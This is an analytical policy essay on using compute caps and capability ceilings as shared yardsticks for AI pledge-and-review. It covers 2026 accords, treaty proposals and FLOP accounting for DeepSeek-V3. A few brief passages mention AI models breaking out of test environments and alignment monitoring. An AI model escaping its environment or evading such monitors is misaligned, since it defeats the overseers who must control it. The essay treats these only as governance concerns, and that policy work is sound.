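# Compute caps and capability ceilings as yardsticks for judging AI pledges

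## What a stocktake needs from a reference point

Compute caps and capability ceilings are two ways to limit AI development. A compute cap limits how much computing may be used for something, most often training a single model. A capability ceiling limits what a model may be able to do, however little computing went into it. A national regulator could enforce either one against a company. A group of countries could also use either one as a shared level for judging whether their separate AI pledges add up to enough.

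Climate diplomacy supplies the model for that job. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own pledge, reports on its progress every two years, and writes a new pledge every five. The parties also hold a global stocktake every five years, in which they compare the combined effect of all the pledges with the treaty's shared temperature goal. Suppose three countries pledge to cut their yearly emissions to 10, 8 and 6 units, and climate models put the total compatible with the goal at 20. Even if all three keep their word, their emissions will add up to 24, and the stocktake will show a gap of 4 units. The parties then use that gap to argue for stronger pledges in the next round, but no country has broken a rule or faces a penalty. Diplomats call this arrangement pledge-and-review.

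Without the 20, the exercise would be just a round of speeches. The number serves as a reference point, a shared level or limit against which the parties judge their pledges. Climate negotiators can have one because their pledges convert into a common unit, tonnes of greenhouse gas, and climate science connects tonnes to degrees of warming. AI negotiators would start with no common unit and no established science connecting pledges to goals. A goal such as keeping humans in control of AI is stated in words, while the pledges might concern chips, tests or reporting rules.

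### Training, computing and testing

Developers make a modern AI model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. In pretraining, traditionally the largest part, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful attempts at a task. The finished model uses more computing each time it answers a question, a process called inference. Many models do better on hard problems when they have more computing to reason with, so their ability is not fixed when training ends.

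Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single step of arithmetic. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, like kilometres driven, while FLOP/s measures its rate, like kilometres per hour. A data centre that sustains 10^18 FLOP/s for 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, performs 10^25 FLOP. A pledge that limits FLOP restricts a training run, while one that limits FLOP/s restricts the hardware a country may operate. Under a FLOP/s limit, slow hardware can still reach a large total if it runs for long enough.

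Developers find out what a model can do through capability evaluations, which set the model tasks and score the results. In an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, the tasks might be steps towards a cyberattack or a biological weapon. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, links the rise of these evaluations to the fact that larger models can develop new abilities that their developers neither intended nor predicted. So a developer can plan the FLOP total of a training run before it starts, but learns much of what the model can do only once there is a model to test. A government that limits compute can therefore act earlier than one that limits capability, but with less information.

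### Caps, triggers and ceilings

A figure of 10^25 FLOP, chosen only for illustration, could serve as a trigger or a cap. If it is a trigger, a developer whose run passes it must notify the government or test the model, and may then carry on. If it is a cap, no run may pass it. A capability ceiling instead limits what models can do. If the parties prohibit models that can carry out AI research with no human involvement, a model with that ability breaches the ceiling whether it took 10^23 or 10^27 FLOP to train.

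People often call triggers, caps and ceilings "thresholds", which causes confusion in a stocktake. Passing a trigger is ordinary, lawful conduct, so counting the runs above it measures how busy the industry is, not whether anyone's pledge is strong enough. A cap or ceiling can serve as a reference point because exceeding it counts as failure, and it need not bind any single party. In the climate example, the comparison worked even though the 20 units bound none of the three countries.

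### Six tests

A limit that would make a decent law can still make a poor reference point. Six tests help identify which limits would work, but meeting one test can make it harder to meet another.

The parties need to be able to measure the reference point. Two competent teams working separately on the same model or data centre should get roughly the same figure and know roughly how wrong it might be. If the likely error is a factor of three and the leading countries are all within a factor of two of the limit, the review cannot determine whether any of them is over it. Compute seems to meet this requirement well because it is a count. A capability figure depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, so it means little without a description of the test that produced it.

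Figures also have to be comparable across parties, which depends partly on common accounting and partly on how the figures combine. Emissions can be added together because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. But if the danger from AI lies in one very capable model, the collective figure that matters is the size of the largest training run anywhere, and one party can keep that figure high even if all the others hold back. Caps on each country's total computing could be added together, but they would address a different concern. Negotiators therefore need to choose a rule for combining the figures as well as a unit.

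A reference point should also track the danger, but the more closely a measure does so, the less the parties are likely to agree on its value. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out several options for American regulation. One sets minimum shares of a company's compute for serving outside customers and for safety work done in the open. Another would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. They describe these, together with an outright pause, as "imperfect proxies for the actual goal", which is lower risk. If governments could run it well, they would prefer a regime that limits risk directly, for example to less than 1% existential risk per month. But they concede that risk assessment is subjective, and that this leaves the regime more exposed to a malicious or incompetent government.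 Subjectivity is a bigger problem between countries, because two rival governments could argue almost indefinitely about a monthly probability of extinction, whereas an auditor can check the date on which a model finished training.

The fourth test is whether the measure keeps its meaning over time. A tonne of carbon dioxide will do about the same harm in ten years as it does now, but a FLOP will probably produce more ability, because algorithmic efficiency rises as developers find methods that need less compute for the same result. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After five years, a training run at the cap would produce a model that would have needed 32 times as much compute at the start. The parties would all be complying with the cap, but it would no longer limit the ability they had cared about. A capability ceiling avoids this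 problem, though its tests also become less useful over time, since a test can't separate the leading models once they all score close to full marks.

A stocktake needs to measure how close each country is to a limit, as well as whether the country has crossed it. If the parties can check only for a breach, they can find none at meeting after meeting until one has already happened, which is too late for the review to serve its purpose. How much margin is comfortable depends on how fast the measured quantity grows. If it doubles every six months and the parties meet every two years, a country at one tenth of the limit at one meeting will be at 1.6 times the limit at the next. If they meet every five years, as under the Paris Agreement, it will be at about 100 times the limit. This suggests that the parties to an AI stocktake would have to meet much more often than those in the climate one,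 or else act on forecasts.

Finally, the measure has to be hard to game. A company facing a cap on single runs might split one run into two and combine the results, or shift work into a phase that the rule does not count. Companies usually want high scores on capability tests, and the usual way to cheat is to train on the questions. But a company near a capability ceiling wants a low score, which it can get simply by testing lazily. Lifland and colleagues recommend including some private benchmarks, whose questions companies cannot see in advance, and giving third parties access to unreleased models. Private questions help against training on the test, but only third-party access does much about lazy testing.

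### Whether any collective number existed in early December 2026

Three documents from the second half of 2026 came closest to a shared commitment on the pace or safety of AI development, but none contains a collective number.

The earliest is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 a few days later, when the blogger Simon Willison wrote about it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They ask Washington to support international work on technical and institutional ways for the world to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,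 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they do not ask any company to slow down now, and that their wording is careful and slightly vague.

The letter's vagueness had a purpose. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi, who reprinted the letter in full and endorsed it, argues that people could sign without agreeing on when to intervene or how grave the danger is. The same post includes an objection from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that the phrase "emerging risks" could cover both today's models breaking out of test environments and future machines displacing humanity. Both are probably right, but Soares's point is the bigger problem for a stocktake. Lifland and colleagues take pacing to mean moderating when AIs "above a specified capability level" arrive in a given jurisdiction. The letter doesn't specify that level, and anyone who did would have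 to say which danger they meant. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), goes a little further by proposing that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. A rate could in principle also serve as a reference point, if there were a scale to measure it on.

President Trump and leading executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises its four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives all the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord creates no new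 legal requirement, though its text leaves room for later laws, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

On paper, the Accord has much of the structure of pledge-and-review, since each party designs its own measures, someone checks them, and the parties meet. It lacks an equivalent of the 20. The outside auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026), which means as intended by the company concerned. Two companies that accept very different levels of risk could both pass, and the auditors' findings would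 not combine into an assessment of the industry as a whole. The parties are also six American companies and one government, so the Accord would need substantial rebuilding to support a stocktake among countries.

Britain's plan does involve an agreement between countries. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that AI would be at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, with the aim of agreeing common global principles and standards (B.T., *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026). On 30 November the government named the intended agreement the Manchester Compact and set out four guardrails (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). The guardrails are that AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report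 incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should have confidence that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four principles comes with a figure for compute or capability. A review could ask each government whether it has an incident-reporting rule, but it could not measure how close the world is to losing control of AI, which is the danger Burnham had in mind. The prime minister quoted a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, said that capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee them, a judgement about which the institute "remain highly uncertain". In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham offers the principles as the start of a conversation, so it would be unfair to judge them as a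 finished text.

A shared numerical measure could still emerge, most likely in the new international standards. The institute is due to publish details of these before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. The politics look difficult. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) makes American and Chinese participation a condition of success. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. Companies have moved faster than governments here too. In early December several of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, signed ten Dumfries House Principles on what LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes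 as "responsible development".

More definite limits have so far come from proposals that no group of countries has adopted. Researchers have drafted treaties with compute limits measured in FLOP, OpenAI has called for limits on superintelligence, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that includes speed limits.

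## Choosing what a compute cap limits and where to set it

Most proposals for compute caps limit the FLOP used in a training run. A cap could also limit the FLOP a developer uses to modify a finished model, the speed of a cluster of chips, a country's total stock of chips, or the share of computing that goes into making models more capable. These caps would stop quite different projects, so the choice of what to limit matters at least as much as where to set the limit.

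### What the cap could count

A limit on FLOP per training run applies to the projects most likely to produce the world's most capable model. Such runs need thousands of specialised chips, so a government has a fair chance of noticing one before it ends. The limit's weak point is how it defines a run. In a technique called distillation, developers use a large model to write training data for a small one, which gains much of the large model's ability while its own run stays far below the cap. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes adding the compute used to train the large model to the small model's total. But his scheme doesn't count attempts that a person chose to discard, so a company could still use several times the capped amount of compute to find out what works.

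Post-training needs its own limit because so many large models already exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23. They estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Developers have published many of these models for anyone to download, so no government can stop people running them, but a limit on further training could restrict how much people change them. The treaty therefore treats any training of a pre-treaty model as post-training. This limit would miss improvements that need little or no training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, points out that fine-tuning can raise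 a model's abilities with far less compute than pretraining, and better prompting involves no training at all.

A limit on FLOP/s applies to a cluster, a group of chips connected closely enough to work on one job. Scher and colleagues would allow clusters faster than 16 H100s only in monitored facilities. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At an optimistic but realistic pace, they need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so anyone training in secret on a permitted cluster would take a very long time to reach the cap. Spreading the work over several sites is an obvious way to evade the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepMind research that cut the bandwidth needed between chips about a hundredfold with comparable results. A cluster limit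 also covers data centres that use the same chips to serve customers and never train anything.

Counting all the chips in a country would cover chips spread across sites and help guard against a crash national programme. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that after three years of investment at $244 billion a year, the United States could manage a 100-day training run of at most about 1.2×10^29 FLOP, thousands of times the compute behind GPT-4. But a total doesn't show whether the chips are running a million small jobs or one enormous one. A million H100s at half their rated speed would perform about 4×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. To rule out even a 10^25 FLOP run in that time, a country could keep only about 2,300 H100s, which would end most of its AI services.

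Lifland and colleagues propose that companies devote minimum shares of their compute to customers and open safety work, which limits how much is left for advancing capabilities. This approach doesn't require knowing how many FLOP are dangerous, and it lets companies keep growing. But the limit grows with the company. If a company may spend a fifth of its compute on capabilities research and its total compute doubles, the amount it may spend on that research doubles too. Lifland and colleagues recommend that the government adjust the minimums as it measures what frontier models can do. That would help, but the limit would then depend heavily on the capability measurements. Shares are also awkward to use between countries, because a tenth of a large country's compute can exceed all of a small country's.

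FLOP per run, with a post-training limit and a cluster limit to support it, seems the best of these for a stocktake concerned with the most capable model anywhere. A chip total or a share would suit parties more worried about the overall pace of research.

### The numbers on offer

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only four specify levels, while the others concentrate on verification. Three of the four are described above. The fourth is *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues that aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The first two columns of figures below are Koopmanschap and Barten's, and the last column compares them with other versions of the proposals.

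| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licensed, monitored or reported above | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | Their own paper mentions 10^25 as an example of a ceiling that brings closer scrutiny |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP per run; 10^23 FLOP of post-training | 10^22 FLOP per run; clusters above 16 H100s | Same figures in the draft treaty |
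| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP; 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s | Miotti's 2023 treaty had a ban from 10^24 FLOP and regulation from 10^21 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s | Same figures, but the FLOP/s limits apply to models in use, and the lower pair starts a duty to report |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is the least certain. They describe 10^25 FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite. Crossing it leads to more scrutiny, so it is closer to a trigger than a cap. But Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the table may reflect what the group meant.

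Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, from *How to not build AGI*, the chapter that sets out the plan, limits how fast a finished model may compute while producing its outputs. That is roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100s. The cap doesn't limit training clusters, so a country could comply with it and still train on a larger cluster, as long as the run stayed below 10^27 FLOP.

Miotti's figures changed the most. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the 10^27 cap that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to *A Narrow Path*. That plan's lower figures match those in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief by ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti founded. The brief would require a licence for training above 10^25 FLOP and for data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s, but it contains no ban at 10^27 FLOP.

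### Why the caps are a thousandfold apart

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence before training it. They chose 10^24 FLOP because it was slightly below some of the stronger models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3×10^24, and they didn't think models trained at that scale were dangerous yet. They also wanted a buffer, since better algorithms would let a 10^24 run produce a more capable model by the time a treaty took effect. In a separate post on its thresholds, MIRI imagines a treaty taking effect in one or two years. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. A run at the cap would cost around a million dollars, so the ban would affect far more than a few giant companies.

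The 10^22 level for monitoring has a more practical basis. It is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident, and models trained at that scale have so far seemed innocuous. Inspectors would check that monitored runs used only approved methods.

Aguirre instead chose a cap of 10^27, larger than any training run at the time. The cap is meant as a backstop against a runaway to superintelligence, while heavy legal liability and licensing deal with systems below it. Aguirre accepts that a compute limit is unlikely to stop artificial general intelligence powerful enough to disrupt society "unless it is quite low", so the cap doesn't imply that every system below it is safe.

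Differences in aim don't explain the whole gap. *A Narrow Path* and MIRI's treaty both aim to prevent superintelligence for a long time, yet their caps differ by a factor of a thousand. This may be partly because the plans differ in how much else they prohibit. ControlAI's brief would ban AIs that improve other AIs, or that break out of their assigned environment, even below its compute thresholds. MIRI's treaty relies heavily on compute limits but also bans much of the research that would make compute more productive. It needs that ban because the compute required for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. At that rate, a 10^24 run would achieve in a little over six years what takes 10^27 now.

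A higher cap is easier to enforce, because smaller runs fit in smaller buildings and are easier to hide. MIRI's team notes that 100,000 chips working on a 10^26 run are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips working on a 10^24 run, but decided not to give this consideration much weight. Koopmanschap and Barten, who studied enforcement directly, think that finding hidden facilities is the part of a treaty most likely to fail as the cap is lowered.

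Nobody knows how to calculate how much compute would produce a dangerous model, so none of these numbers comes from such a calculation, and a thousandfold range seems reasonable. Researchers can estimate how a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises, but only if the algorithms and the quality of the data stay fixed, and they would still have to connect the error to some danger. MIRI's team acknowledges that its cap is a gamble that 10^24 FLOP would not be enough for superintelligence with the algorithms available when the treaty began.

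### Why a legal trigger can't simply become a cap

Some laws already set compute thresholds, and negotiators might be tempted to borrow one. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to evaluate them, manage the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning, and requires the largest developers to publish safety plans. President Trump has issued an order aimed at state AI laws. At the federal level, President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report on models above 10^26 FLOP and on clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

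All three work as filters that select models for closer attention, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that a training threshold should prompt further scrutiny rather than settle the matter. A filter can catch too many models and still be useful. Suppose 30 models exceed a trigger and only two turn out to be dangerous. The developers of the other 28 have done some unnecessary testing, but regulators have found the two dangerous ones. A cap at the same level would block the 28 useful models as well. If the parties raised the cap to allow those models, the two dangerous ones might also fit under it, and no further test would follow.

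MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 as of 2025, all of which would have violated a cap set at the EU's trigger. Models would soon exceed a cap at the Californian level too. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Under a trigger, that growth mostly means more paperwork and perhaps a higher threshold later, but the parties to a cap have agreed to prevent it.

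Setting a trigger also doesn't mean that anyone has judged models below it to be safe. A reader of MIRI's post suggested that lawmakers had based their numbers on what was politically feasible rather than on safety analysis, and the MIRI respondent agreed. The repeated use of 10^25 is therefore weak evidence that a cap should be set there. It is the threshold for testing duties under EU law, for reporting in Aguirre's proposal and for licensing in ControlAI's. Koopmanschap and Barten's table lists it as the threshold for an outright ban in the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

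### Starting above the cap

The leading companies publish little about the compute behind their newest models, so comparisons with the frontier rely on outside estimates. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a study of the energy and hardware available for computing, takes 3×10^26 FLOP as the size of a frontier training run. That is 300 times the cap in MIRI's treaty, 30 times the 10^25 listed for Al Ramiah and colleagues, and a little under a third of 10^27. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that the compute in frontier training runs grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. If that continued, frontier runs would grow from 3×10^26 to 10^27 FLOP in less than a year.

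So a stocktake that adopted one of the lower caps would find the world in breach at its first meeting, and one that adopted the highest might find a breach at its second. A limit can reasonably be set below what already exists. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and to the START treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union each had to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads.

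The comparison is limited because a training run can't be undone the way a ship can be scrapped. A government could order a company to delete a model, but copies that other people had downloaded would survive. If the reference point were the largest run ever completed, the parties would stay in breach permanently, whatever they pledged. The stocktake would therefore have to count only runs that began after an agreed date and leave older models to the post-training limit. Even then, companies would have a reason to rush to start large runs before that date.

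With such a date in place, a breach at the start could be informative. Suppose three countries pledge to allow no new runs above 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP. Against a cap of 10^24, the pledges leave the world a hundredfold over, and that gap would not shrink even if every country but the first stopped training models entirely. Against a cap of 10^27, the same pledges leave a tenfold margin, and no country would need to tighten its pledge. The choice of cap determines in advance whether the pledges pass the first stocktake, so countries with large AI companies would have a strong reason to fight for the higher number.

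The parties might avoid that fight by agreeing on a ceiling that falls in steps. MIRI's *Summary* describes a gradual route to its treaty in which the United States and China first tell each other about major training runs, then negotiate limits they can verify. A falling ceiling would suit that approach and give each review a benchmark for progress, but in the early years it would permit the runs that MIRI considers reckless.

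### Compute as a stand-in for risk

The case for limiting compute is mostly that it is very convenient. Governments can act on a compute figure early and check it afterwards. Compute also depends on hardware that only a few companies can make. Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Large clusters are expensive and hard to move, unlike software, which crosses borders at almost no cost. A high compute threshold doesn't affect most universities and small companies, because they can't afford to reach it.

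Al Ramiah and colleagues also argue that tests for dangerous capabilities can find only the dangers somebody has thought to test for, while a cap on training also restricts models whose dangers nobody has foreseen. This is probably the best reason to prefer a compute cap to a capability ceiling. It supports a cap more strongly than a trigger, because a model that reaches a trigger typically goes through those same tests.

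However, compute is at best an indirect measure of harm. Aguirre calls it "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk", and either proxy can fail. More training compute lowers a model's prediction error quite smoothly, but practical abilities can improve suddenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic before performance rose sharply at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer scale would show steady improvement. They may be right about arithmetic, but all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right measure, as with instructions for making a weapon, which either work or don't.

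The link between capability and risk is no stronger. A model trained only on virology could be more dangerous than a much larger general assistant, and Aguirre accepts that some specialised systems deserve more scrutiny than their general ability would suggest. A compute cap would also treat two models with identical compute the same way, even if they differed in their safeguards or in who had access to them.

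Defenders of compute thresholds usually answer that no single measure has to do everything. LawAI, a legal research institute, made the related point in comments to a Californian working group that most characteristics governments regulate vary continuously, and governments draw legal lines anyway. This answers the complaint that a model just above the cap is hardly different from one just below it. It is a weaker answer to the problem of the virology model, which could be far below the cap and still be the most dangerous model in the world.

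When a compute threshold serves as a trigger, the usual remedy for its inaccuracy is to examine the model more closely once it crosses the threshold. A cap used in a stocktake has no such second stage, so any mismatch between compute and capability carries over into the assessment of the parties' pledges. As a partial remedy, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest keeping compute as the limit but adjusting it with a broad set of capability tests. The parties would lower the cap when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models had needed. This would keep the cap closer to what models can do, though the researchers leave open which tests to use and want a large safety margin until testing improves.

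## Counting the compute in a training run

Developers usually estimate the number of operations in a training run, from either the model's design or the chips used and the run's duration, rather than counting them one at a time. Both methods depend on decisions about what to include, so two careful people can arrive at totals several times apart for the same run. An agreement with a compute cap would have to specify what to include.

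### Counting from the model

Researchers call a model's internal numbers its parameters. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, it multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a sum, so this forward pass takes about two operations per parameter. A backward pass then works out how to change the parameters to reduce the model's error. It takes about four operations per parameter, because at each layer the computer calculates how the error depends on the parameters and also how it depends on the layer's inputs. Together that makes six:

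training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Some models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any given token. For those, Epoch AI counts only the active parameters. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its developer gives the pretraining data as 14.8 trillion tokens in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

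6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Anyone who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get about 6 × 10^25, eighteen times as much.

The formula leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. That compute grows with the length of the text but is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP using the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 using a more detailed count.

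The gap is wider for DeepSeek-V3. The formula implies 222 billion FLOP per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek's own engineers, gives about 250 billion, which brings the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The 250 billion figure counts only the half of the attention calculation that the model needs. Some engineers count all of it, in which case the speeds that Zhao and colleagues measured imply about 280 billion FLOP per token and a total of 4.1 × 10^24. The developer's own data therefore support three defensible totals, the highest about a quarter above the lowest.

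### Counting from the hardware

The second method starts from the chips:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Erben and colleagues give a typical utilisation range of 20% to 60% for language models.

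DeepSeek pretrained its model on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China, and reports using 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. Each chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so at full speed the cluster would have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The first method's figure of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP therefore implies utilisation of just under 35%.

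This agreement doesn't confirm much, because the 35% comes from dividing one total by the other. Zhao and colleagues report a utilisation of 38.9%, which gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and matches the total implied by their 250 billion FLOP per token. But that match is also partly circular, because the hardware method uses a number from the model method: engineers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed each second by the FLOP per token, then dividing by the peak speed. The counters already in H100s could give a more independent figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists them as able to track FLOP.

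An outsider who knows the chip-hours still has to guess the utilisation and the number format. A chip can store each number in 16 bits or in 8, and with 8 it gives up precision to work about twice as fast. For DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, the guesses lead to these totals:

| Assumed utilisation | Total FLOP at 16-bit peak | Total FLOP at 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
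| 30% | 2.8 × 10^24 | 5.7 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 3.8 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| 60% | 5.7 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

DeepSeek did most of its heavy arithmetic in 8-bit, so the right-hand column would be a reasonable choice. But the cluster ran at only about 19% of its 8-bit peak, just below the usual range. Assuming 60% utilisation gives an estimate about three times the developer's own figure, which puts the model above the EU's 10^25 threshold.

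An agreement must also specify whether an 8-bit operation counts as a full operation. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models count every operation equally, regardless of precision. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues uses either the number of operations performed or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Under either rule, switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't let a developer perform more operations before reaching a compute threshold. Weighting operations by energy would allow far more low-precision operations, because Erben and colleagues calculate that one 1-bit design uses about 1/38 of the energy of 16-bit arithmetic. They recommend counting all operations equally, as the Commission does.

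### Checking the week for 16 chips

The same arithmetic can test the treaty draft's statement that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins. At 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip, 16 chips together perform 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so 10^22 FLOP takes 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. This assumes the chips run at their 16-bit peak, which they never do in practice. Scher and colleagues get the same 7.3 days by assuming 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, which comes to the same speed.

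At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the run would take 18 days, and reaching the treaty's cap of 10^24 would take five years instead of two. At DeepSeek's measured speed, the run would take about 19 days, even with most of the work in 8-bit. But DeepSeek was coordinating 2,048 chips, and a cluster of 16 should lose less time to communication. A week therefore looks achievable for a very skilled team but too short for most others. It is sensible for a treaty to err toward the shorter estimate, since the people most likely to train in secret may well be skilled.

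### What counts as training

The 2.664 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3 cover pretraining only. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. Together these add less than 5%. The company says its total leaves out earlier research and tests of alternative designs. DeepSeek-V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in the company's R1 series, and the total doesn't include that model's training.

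The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. The table applies the Commission's guidelines to the choices an agreement would have to make.

| Kind of compute | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Training that updates the model | Training a separate reward model, which scores the attempts |
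| Synthetic data, written by a model | Generating private data, including samples the developer discards | Generating data that is publicly accessible |
| Failed and experimental runs | Runs that feed into the final model | Runs that only taught the researchers something |
| Distillation | The smaller model's own training | The larger model's training |
| Fine-tuning an existing model | The original training and the fine-tuning | No general exception |
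| Merged models | Training of all the models combined | No general exception |

The six-operations formula fits reinforcement learning poorly. The model first writes many attempts at a task, at about two operations per active parameter for each token, and the developer may then train on only some of them. An accurate count therefore needs records of both the tokens the model generated and those it trained on. This mattered little when lawmakers drafted the AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90–99% of training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind staff in 2025. The paper cites DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as its pretraining. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. The paper also estimated that compute for reinforcement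 learning was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon exceed that for pretraining.

Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 25% as much compute as pretraining for Microsoft's phi-4, which it describes as a relatively extreme case. The European Commission exempts public data because developers may be unable to tell which public text a model wrote. But the exemption also gives a developer near its limit a reason to publish its synthetic data, since the compute used to generate it would then no longer count. Erben and colleagues would exclude all synthetic data that other models could reuse, partly so that companies making their own data don't fare worse than those buying it. They acknowledge that the AI Act's text supports counting it.

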